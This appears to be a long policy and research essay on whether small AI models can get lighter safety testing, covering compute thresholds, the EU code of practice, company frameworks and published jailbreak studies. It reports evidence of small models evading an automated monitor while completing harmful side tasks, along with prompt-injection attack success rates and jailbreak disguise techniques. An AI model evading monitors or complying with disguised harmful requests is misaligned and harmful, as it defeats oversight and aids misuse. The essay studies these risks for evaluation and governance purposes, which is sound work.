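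Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models. It also describes the best models of their day, not typical ones. Nor does it mean that developers need eleven times less compute each year, because they often train small models on far more data than before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a little under threefold a year. It also reports that the price of running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for better hardware.

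The most important qualification is that the densing law does not appear to apply to factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions that they could not answer by reasoning, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. If the law applied to such facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models it rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li explains that better training can make reasoning more compact, but a model has to store each arbitrary fact somewhere, and a parameter holds only about 2 to 4 bits.

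Parameter count is a reasonable measure of how many obscure facts a model can hold, and the Safety Gap Toolkit likewise finds that knowledge of dangerous subjects rises with size. Being small is therefore a fairly lasting limit on harms that depend on rare expert knowledge. It is a much weaker limit on reasoning, coding, persuasion, or anything the model can look up.

### When a laptop catches up with the frontier

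Epoch AI most recently estimated, using data up to August 2025, that the best open models that fit on a single gaming GPU match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on a composite index and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The GPU, an RTX 5090, costs up to $2,500 and can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters if their weights are compressed to four bits each. This is hardware for a powerful desktop computer, and phones and most laptops need smaller models.

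A 2026 update covers open models of any size, including those that need a server. Epoch AI reports that the best of them have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, and that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is 8 points on its capability index, where it estimates the frontier has gained an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, so any single figure for the lag is rough.

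OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. If the lag is 6.3 to 12.4 months, a desktop model would match it between mid-February and mid-August 2026. If a laptop model can have only 8 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, capability density must rise another fivefold, which takes 2.3 doublings of 3.5 months each, or about eight more months. A laptop model would then match GPT-5 between mid-October 2026 and late April 2027.

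This estimate could be wrong in either direction. EXAONE-Deep, with 7.8 billion parameters, equaled OpenAI's o1-mini on GPQA Diamond six months after o1-mini's release, much sooner than the same calculation would suggest. But no comparably small model in Epoch AI's data beat it in the next five months, while frontier models kept improving. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models; *How far behind are open models?* finds that they do so by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's lag before adding the eight months moves the laptop date to between spring 2027 and spring 2028. And if Li is right, a laptop model that matches GPT-5 on these benchmarks will still know far fewer facts.

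Defining tiers relative to the frontier works badly as small models become more capable. By the time a laptop can run a model as capable as GPT-5, the frontier will have moved well past GPT-5, and the laptop model will count as "well below the frontier". Tse and colleagues' guidelines would then allow lighter testing for it, even though it could do much of what the most closely tested models of 2025 could do.

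### Why a tier can expire

A model's abilities can also grow after release while its weights stay the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Users can let a model reason for longer, or sample many answers and keep the best. They can embed it in agent software that lets it use tools, see the results and try again. Compression also lets people run a model on hardware that could not run it before.

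Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the chance of success. A model that solves a programming task 10 percent of the time will solve it at least once in 20 attempts about 88 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. This helps only when the user can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for code that either runs or doesn't and hard for a laboratory protocol. Web search helps in another way, by supplying facts that a small model has no room to store.

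*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining the compute used for training with the compute used to produce answers (inference), as a weighted sum of their logarithms:

*a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If the two weights were equal, a hundredfold increase in inference would count as much as a hundredfold increase in training. The measure is crude by the paper's own account, but it shows the difficulty. The developer knows the training term at launch, while users of an open-weight model determine the inference term.

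A tier is therefore valid only for the tools and reasoning budget that the developer tested, and only until better tools or larger budgets become available. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, partly allows for this. It asks developers of the most advanced models to consider other software and the compute available at inference, and to run lighter evaluations at chosen points over the model's life. That works for a closed model. A developer that releases open weights can't recall them, so it has to leave a margin at launch by testing with the best agent software available and assuming that later software will be better.

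### One threshold or several

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Ansari lists four ways to build a very capable model without exceeding a limit on training compute: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. A developer that stays below a single threshold avoids every obligation. Having several thresholds weakens this incentive because each one adds fewer obligations, but it also gives regulators or developers more boundaries to assess and argue over.

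When the Commission published the final code in July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of its Safety & Security Chapter warned that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models". They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Epoch AI has since counted 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The chairs recommended updating the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and exploring capability-based criteria.

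Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold. The Commission can change the number itself, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Ansari lists the original figure as still in force in September.

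Raising the threshold would solve the chairs' problem, but not the problem of small models that outperform the first models above the line. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold works only if models below it remain non-dangerous, and a higher threshold leaves more models below it. Lowering the threshold isn't a good answer either. Puri studied a related question, limits on the compute available to run models. He found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems takes more compute than the disinformation and voice-cloning campaigns he simulated, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work first.

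*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three access tiers based on more than compute. These govern who may have a model, but a developer could use the same method to decide how much safety work it gets. Anyone could download the models in the lowest tier, which are meant for learning. The middle tier, for research and development, would require more identification and monitoring as capability rises. Only vetted organizations could use frontier models, and nobody could download their weights.

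An assessor would rate each model on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its domain, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*capability, *T*autonomy, *T*domain, *T*use and safety)

This rule handles specialized models well. A small model built for biological design might rate 1 on capability and 3 on domain, which would put it in Tier 3, whereas averaging its ratings could leave it near the bottom. To rate capability, Toh and Jain would use compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests together, but compute could only set a minimum tier.

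Under this rule, every additional rating is another chance to place a model too high. If each of the four ratings has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly exceeding 1, about a third of the models that belong in Tier 1 will end up above it. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes do the rating, but they also note that public repositories host millions of models. Autonomy is especially hard to rate because much of it comes from the software around the model, so the same downloaded weights could belong in Tier 1 on one person's laptop and in Tier 3 on another's.

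### The case for a crude measure

Compute and parameter count are practical measures because a developer knows both before training begins, early enough to budget for safety work and book outside testers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds, arguing that compute is quantifiable and objective and lets regulators act early, whereas capability tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. It proposes using those tests to revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Compute is harder to check than the paper suggests because companies don't always disclose it, but anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model.

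Compute also predicts capability better than the misclassified models suggest. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest scores developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models held for later ones with an error below 2 percent, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising.

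Compute is a good way to identify models that certainly need expensive tests, but low compute is a poor reason to excuse a model from all testing, since small models can be strong in a single domain or gain abilities after release. For a small model, a developer can cheaply run automated quizzes in the riskiest domains, with tools switched on, and check whether any of the training data was specialized in one of those domains. Another inexpensive option, available for some models under the EU code, is comparison with a model that has already passed.

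## Clearing a small model on the strength of tests of a larger one

Most developers already clear their weaker models by comparing them with stronger ones. A company tests its strongest model for help with weapons and cyberattacks and judges the risk acceptable. It then reasons that a weaker model in the same family can't be more dangerous, so it tests that model less. This saves a lot, because the company needs to run its most expensive tests, those with experts or human participants, only once per family.

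Let *D* be the most dangerous help a model can give in one domain, such as biology, and let *L* be the most that the developer will accept. If *D*(large) ≤ *L* and *D*(small) ≤ *D*(large), then *D*(small) ≤ *L*. The large model's result is an upper bound on the small one's danger. The argument is valid, but it clears the small model only if both premises are true.

### When the upper bound holds

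*D* has to describe the large model without its safeguards. Suppose the limit on some scale of danger is 20. The large model scores 60 unprotected, and a filter brings it down to 6, so the developer releases it. A small sibling that scores 40 unprotected is less capable, but without the filter it is at twice the limit. The large model's result justifies releasing the small one only if the small one runs behind an equally good filter, which nobody can guarantee for open weights.

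The small model also has to be weaker in the domain in question, not just on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026 whose parameter count Anthropic does not publish, is less capable than Opus 5 on most tests. But Anthropic (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and the stronger Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic knew this only because it had tested Haiku 5.5 directly. The result did not change its conclusion about the model's risk, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to turn those predictions into new designs.

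Finally, the tests must draw out at least as much capability from the large model as users will later get from the small one. Under the European Commission's code of practice, evaluators should be as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as likely attackers are. Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make its gpt-oss models through fine-tuning before releasing them. If a developer tests a large closed model only in the form customers use, the results may set too low a bound on what the small model can do.

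The comparison also stops working once the large model exceeds the danger threshold, because the small model may be dangerous too. Developers then need to test the small model itself or compare it with a model less capable than the large one. As frontier models cross more of these thresholds, developers can clear fewer small models this way.

### Behavior needs its own tests

How often a model refuses depends heavily on its training, and a bound on its knowledge doesn't limit how often it complies. In the Safety Gap Toolkit's results, compliance had no consistent relation to model size. Anthropic's refusal rates for its own models, in percent, don't follow capability closely either. It measured them without the extra safeguards in its products:

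| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 58.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5 | 87.5 |

The differences among the four newer models are too small to mean much, since the coding test has only 61 harmful requests (each run ten times) and the computer test has only 112 tasks. The large difference is between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, which are a year apart. Within this group, a model's generation predicts its refusals better than its tier does.

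A weaker model can be more vulnerable to attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with two government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5.5 in 1.0 percent of cases and against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1 percent. When Haiku was operating a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded in 24.4 percent. A developer that assumed Opus's result for Haiku would have underestimated the overall rate sevenfold. The rate for Haiku 4.5 was 83.2 percent, so a small model can improve greatly, but only if its developer tests for the problem and works to fix it.

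Tone with vulnerable users varies even between strong models. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was warmer and briefer than Opus 5 in long conversations about disordered eating, but more likely to comment on a user's body in a photo. Mythos 5.1 sometimes treated self-harm as a valid way of coping. Anthropic reduced both problems on its own chat site through the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't get those instructions. A test of weapons knowledge would not have revealed either problem, in these models or in a smaller model from the same family.

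The risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions depends on both its behavior and its capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the model misbehaved less often in automated tests than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In June 2026, however, Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Sonnet 5 but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier. Lower capability does limit what a misbehaving model can do undetected. When an automated monitor couldn't read the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 completed a harmful side task undetected 6 percent of the time on one test, compared with 49 percent for Opus 5.5. But part of this difference arose because Haiku often declined to try, which Anthropic could not have learned by testing Opus.

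### What Google has promised for Gemma

Google has given two different reasons for how much it tests its open Gemma models. When it released the first ones in February 2024, Google (2024) wrote that it had held them to "a higher bar for evaluating risk of abuse or harm" than its proprietary models, because developers had fewer ways to limit the misuse of open models. The evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to copy itself.

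In March 2025, Google released Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) described Google's approach as "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities" and explained that thorough tests of more capable models often inform the assessment of less capable ones. But Gemma 3 had become better at science and mathematics, so Google ran additional tests of whether it could help someone create harmful substances. The results indicated a low level of risk.

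The additional tests are the best part of this approach. Google used general performance in science, which is easy to measure, to decide when to run a specific test rather than rely on a comparison alone. But the announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the decision. Farabet and Warkentin don't give the score that prompted the tests, name the more capable models, or state which of the four sizes Google tested.

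The two statements are compatible because the 2024 one concerns how much risk Google will accept, and the 2025 one concerns how much testing it takes to establish the risk. An open model can face a stricter limit and still need little testing if it is far below that limit. But a stricter limit makes a closed model's result weaker evidence that an open model is acceptable. If Google accepted a danger score of up to 20 for a closed model and only 10 for an open one, a closed model that scored 15 would pass, but its result would not be enough to clear a weaker, related open model, which could still score above 10.

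Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026). On its product page, *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind promises "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols as our proprietary models". Infrastructure security protects the systems where a company builds and stores its models. It does not determine what the models will refuse or what weapons knowledge they contain, so this promise includes neither the higher bar of 2024 nor the tailored testing of 2025.

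The page's benchmark scores, in percent, show why the difference matters. E2B and E4B are the two Gemma 4 sizes for phones and similar devices:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 |

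The Gemma 3 family's science skills prompted Google to run additional tests. About a year later, Google's smallest phone model, Gemma 4 E2B, matched the science score of the largest Gemma 3. The comparison slightly favors Gemma 4, because the newer models reason at length before they answer. Still, if that level of science performance called for a specific test in 2025, it calls for one in a phone model too, however far the frontier has moved since. Google also can't clear E2B simply by citing its tests of Gemma 3, because E2B is stronger in mathematics and programming, though weaker in broad knowledge. Google would need a reference model at least as good as E2B at everything relevant.

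### What Meta carried over to Llama 3.2

Meta gave its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models the same safety mitigations as Llama 3, but it did not repeat the most expensive tests. *Llama-3.2-1B*, Meta's September 2024 model card for both sizes, describes them as "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". Meta had tested whether the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models could meaningfully help someone attack with chemical or biological weapons, and it determined that this testing also applied to the small models. For cyberattacks, it had studied whether the 405-billion-parameter model made people better and faster at hacking and whether it could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. Meta "broadly" believed that those tests also applied to the small models.

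This is convincing as an upper bound on capability. The small models learned partly by imitating the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so they are unlikely to outperform all the larger models in the family in a dangerous subject. They are also much weaker. On MMLU, a broad exam, the 1-billion model scored 49.3 percent and the 3-billion model 63.4, compared with 69.4 for the 8-billion model, which is itself far smaller than the models Meta used for the weapons tests. The toolkit's scores on questions close to biological weapons follow the same order.

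The card omits both the results of the weapons tests and which versions of the models Meta tested. The released 405-billion-parameter model complied with only 3 percent of the toolkit's dangerous biology questions. If Meta tested that version, a low result could reflect refusals instead of a lack of knowledge, and it would not carry over to a small model whose refusals someone had removed. If Meta tested a version that answered everything, the larger model's result is still an upper bound for the small one.

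Meta put the small models through several rounds of safety and preference training instead of assuming that behavior would carry over. The training included borderline requests so that the models would not refuse harmless ones. Meta also warned that systems built on smaller models "will have a different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff" than larger ones, meaning that the same training can produce different behavior in a smaller model. For phones, it recommended lighter safeguards, such as its 1-billion-parameter filter or a mobile-optimized version of it.

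Someone running Llama on a phone may therefore have less protection than someone using the large model through a well-run service, even though Meta applied the same mitigations to both. Developers who build on the small models have to find out how large the difference is, but the card contains dozens of capability scores and no refusal rates. For the compressed phone versions, Meta reports how much compression reduced accuracy but not whether it changed what the models refuse.

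### The EU code's conditions

The European code sets explicit conditions for this kind of comparison. It applies only to models that pose systemic risk, so it doesn't cover an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and matters mainly for smaller versions of frontier models. It starts from the principle that scrutiny, particularly the detail of documentation and reporting, should be proportionate to the risk. Developers also don't have to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate.

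The comparison begins with a safe reference model. It must either have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes is true of the developer's own models. There must also be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The allowance for older models is generous, because it lets a developer use a reference model that never went through the full assessment.

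A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
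3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioral tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think it is higher.

The developer must also leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the larger model. These conditions require much more than the usual argument that a weaker model is safer. A model with lower capability scores can still fail to meet them if it refuses harmful requests less reliably than the larger model or lacks that model's filter.

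Meeting these conditions mainly exempts a model from outside scrutiny. For each risk where the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to hire independent evaluators or give outside researchers free access to monitor the model after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office that the code requires for a developer's most capable models. It must still put appropriate safeguards in place, report serious incidents, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

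A hypothetical developer has three models, all above the EU's compute threshold. Model A is the strongest. It has passed the full assessment and runs only on the developer's servers, behind a filter. Model B is a cheaper version of Model A behind the same filter. Model C is the smallest and specializes in code, and the developer wants to publish its weights.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
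| General benchmark | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Biology benchmark | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Cyber benchmark | 60 | 52 | 66 |
| Filter | yes | yes | users can remove it |

B scores lower than A on everything and has the same protection, so it probably qualifies for both biology and cyberattacks. C does not qualify for cyberattacks because its score there is six points higher than A's. C scores well below A in biology, but it lacks A's filter. If A's risk was acceptable only because of that filter, its absence is a known difference that could materially raise the risk. The developer would need outside evaluators for C in both domains but not for B, even though C has the lowest general score. The developer would also have to compare the models on the two other risks the code names, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

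If an incident a year later shows that A's biology risk was not acceptable, A is no longer a safe reference model. The developer must then find another reference for B or complete everything it had skipped, within six months. That is workable for a closed model, which the developer can restrict or withdraw in the meantime. But the developer could not take back copies of an open-weight model, even if it finished the missing assessment. A developer should therefore leave a much wider margin before it clears an open-weight model by comparing it with another model.

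The conditions also don't clearly prevent a model cleared by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one, so risk could rise gradually from one model to the next. A related exemption has a similar weakness. The code doesn't require developers to protect a model's weights from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief could download the better one, but the exemption covers more models as open ones improve.

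### Tiers in company frameworks

Companies can reduce a small model's protections as well as its testing. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 2 standard, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under the stricter Level 3. Anthropic said its tests had found only limited risks of Haiku 4.5 helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, defined the standards as sets of technical and operational measures. Level 3 protections include filters against weapons requests, vetted access for users who need an exemption, and stronger security for the weights. Haiku 4.5 still received safety tuning, and the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes substantial post-training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

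A year later, Haiku no longer qualified for lighter protection against known weapons. Anthropic assumes that Haiku 5.5 could substantially help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and gives it the same safeguards against this as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. However, because Haiku 5.5 is "not at the frontier", Anthropic ran only automated tests, without the experts and participants it also uses to test stronger models. Anthropic could not have cleared Haiku at this threshold by comparing it with the stronger models, because it treats them as having crossed the threshold too. Such a comparison was enough at the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, because Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had not reached it and Haiku 5.5 is much less capable than either.

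Testing a model less is sensible if it still gets full safeguards, because the likely error does little harm. If the automated tests overrated Haiku, it has a filter it didn't need. Combining less testing with lighter safeguards would be riskier, since an error could leave a dangerous model unprotected.

Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, is a closer case. Anthropic's reason for concluding that it does not reach the higher thresholds was that Opus 5.5 does not. But Sonnet scores 167.93 on Anthropic's capability index and Opus scores 169.12, and Sonnet is weaker on most tests, though not all. Because the models are so close, the clearance depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic tested Opus. Anthropic nevertheless gave Sonnet the narrower safeguards of Opus 5 instead of the broader biology restrictions on Opus 5.5, because it estimated that Sonnet was much less able than Opus 5.5 to help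 develop novel weapons.

A reference model's risk rating can also change after a developer has used it to assess other models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 assessed the model's alignment risk partly by comparing it with the more capable Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated very low. In August, Anthropic raised its general estimate of this risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Every conclusion that depended on the earlier estimate needed the same correction.

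Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is no longer organized mainly around safety levels. It links capability thresholds to protections and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It also notes that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. That would formalize the practice of applying a larger model's test results to a smaller one. The analysis would have to state which models it covers and what evidence would remove a model from the category.

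Anthropic has also used a weaker model as a safeguard for a stronger one. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for restricted access and Claude Fable 5 for general use. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for both, describes a safeguard that passes some requests about developing frontier language models to a weaker Opus model. The user can still get an answer, but only one that Opus can give. This applies the upper bound to single requests. It works only if Fable's safeguards detect the request and Opus's answer is acceptable. A developer can enforce it only for a model on its own servers.

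Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two kinds of threshold. Critical capability levels mark the point where a model could contribute to severe harm without further protection, and the newer tracked levels mark significant risks at lower capability. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks for a meaningful increase in capability, using evidence such as the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. It "may" make the same check on models that are not at the frontier. This is an easy way to find a weaker model that needs full testing, but Google has not committed to using it every time.

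Google also reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few safeguards. For open weights, it can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. Both provisions make a Gemma model easier to clear as competitors release more models.

OpenAI assigns capability levels by domain, so a model can be High in one domain and below that level in another. This suits specialized small models better than a single overall rank would. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework called for safeguards before release.

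These policies leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Terms such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. The scores measure written commitments in 2025, not how carefully the companies test. Discretion matters most for small models, because a company under pressure to release will find it easiest to skip optional tests on the model that seems least dangerous.

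California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these commitments enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and, according to Stelling and colleagues, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Anthropic's July 2026 policy refers to separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish information about the model but not a framework. Small models fall far below the compute threshold, so in practice the law doesn't cover them, even when the largest companies release them.

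## What public tests of small open models found

Developers publish few refusal rates for their small models, so most of the evidence on how easily people can misuse these models comes from outside researchers. Researchers typically download a model, send it harmful requests, and use a second model, the judge, to check whether each reply complies. They state some requests plainly and disguise others, for instance by setting them in a story, rewording them persuasively, or adding text that a computer search has tuned to the model.

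The results help show whether small models give harmful answers more readily than large ones, and whether size is the reason. A small model might do badly because it has too few parameters to learn to refuse reliably, or because its developer put little safety work into it. The cause matters because a developer can fix the second problem without making the model bigger.

### Plain and disguised requests to twelve models

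Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models, the largest with 671 billion parameters and the smallest with 0.5 billion. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests from two public benchmarks, split evenly among cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and topics close to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Pal then placed the same 400 requests inside published disguises and sent them again. He also counted incoherent replies to the disguised requests, meaning replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. The results, in percent, were:

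| Model | Parameters | Plain requests that succeeded | Disguised requests that succeeded | Incoherent replies | Disguised successes minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
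| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.8 | 65.2 | 21.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8 | 25.4 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0 | 41.0 | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 2.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 1.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.8 |

In both model families tested at several sizes, disguised requests succeeded less often as the models got larger. Their success rate fell from 70.8 to 51.2 to 12.6 percent across the Qwen models and from 65.6 to 53.8 to 17.4 percent across the Llama models. Plain requests succeeded much less often than disguised ones, and their success rate also fell as the models got larger.

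Pal measured the effect of disguises by the change in odds, meaning the number of successful attacks for each failed one. Disguises raised the odds from 0.13 to 2.42 for the smallest Qwen, or about 18-fold, and from 0.018 to 0.144 for the largest, or about eightfold. The natural logarithm of this multiple, called the log-odds shift, is 2.9 for the smallest model and 2.1 for the largest. Percentage points make the difference look larger, with increases of 59.0 for the smallest and 10.8 for the largest, but they are a poor measure here because the smallest Qwen was already failing more often.

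Across all twelve models, the shift was between 1.7 and 2.9, with an average of 2.3 for the small models and 2.0 for the large ones. Disguising a request therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful answer several times at every size, and small models comply with many more disguised requests mainly because they already comply with more plain ones. If that pattern holds, training models to refuse plain harmful requests should also help against disguised ones. For example, if a disguise raises the odds tenfold, a model that complies with 10 percent of plain requests would comply with about 53 percent of disguised ones, while a model that complies with 2 percent of plain requests would comply with only about 17 percent.

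Success rates also varied by type of harm. In ten of the twelve models, disguised requests about cybercrime and fraud each succeeded more often than those about misinformation or weapons. The smallest Qwen complied with 88 percent of the cybercrime requests and 54 percent of the weapons ones. That 34-point gap is much larger than the error in a single category's figure, which can be up to 11 points. A developer that red-teamed a small model only for weapons would miss the areas where it is weakest.

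### How much of the size effect is real

The judge made the most mistakes on the weakest models. One person rechecked about 80 replies from each model, and Pal measured that person's agreement with the judge on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 for the largest Qwen but 0.71 for the smallest, probably because so many of the smallest model's replies were incoherent.

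Even a small error rate in the judge matters for models that rarely fail. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other replies. The largest Qwen's true rate on plain requests would then be 0.9 percent instead of the measured 1.8, because more than half of its apparent successes would be judging errors. The smallest Qwen's rate would barely change, from 11.8 to 12.1 percent. The small model would therefore be 13 times as likely to comply as the large one, up from 7. Under the same assumptions, the average log-odds shifts of small and large models become almost equal, at 2.59 and 2.56, so there is little evidence that disguises affect small models more strongly.

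Judges can be much less accurate than that. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that often failed to recognize refusals of disguised requests. It put the average jailbreak success rate against the paper's 1-billion-parameter models at 52.8 percent, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8 percent. If Pal's judge had overcounted by the same proportion for the smallest Llama and not at all for the largest, their rates would be about 35 and 17 percent, and the smallest model's rate would still be about twice as high.

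Pal also applied a harsh correction that subtracted every incoherent reply, as if the judge had wrongly counted each one as a success. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini then average about 40 percent and the large models about 16, so Pal concludes that the size effect survives. But the correction nearly removes the differences among small models. The 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models score 39.7 and 38.9 percent, and the two small Llama models score 40.9 and 36.4. The remaining size effect is the drop between models of up to 7 billion parameters and models of 70 billion or more.

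Those two groups differ in more than size. Pal ran the small models himself on a free cloud GPU, with their weights compressed to four bits each. He reached the large ones through commercial services, which may have added their own filters. The models also ran with different settings for how randomly they choose words, and the large Llama belongs to a different generation from the small ones. Running one model both on the GPU and through a commercial service would have shown how much the setup matters, but Pal did not do that.

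Compression is probably not the main cause. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that compressed Qwen2.5 models were slightly harder to attack than the originals. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three compressed versions and found no clear loss of safety. But both teams used different compression methods from Pal's, and neither result rules out the effect of filters or settings.

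### Other tests disagree about size

In the largest study of small models so far, Wang and colleagues tested 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 kinds of attack, including simply asking the question. Averaged over all the attacks, the attack success rate was above 40 percent for 61.0 percent of the models. 37.3 percent of the models answered more than half of the questions when asked plainly.

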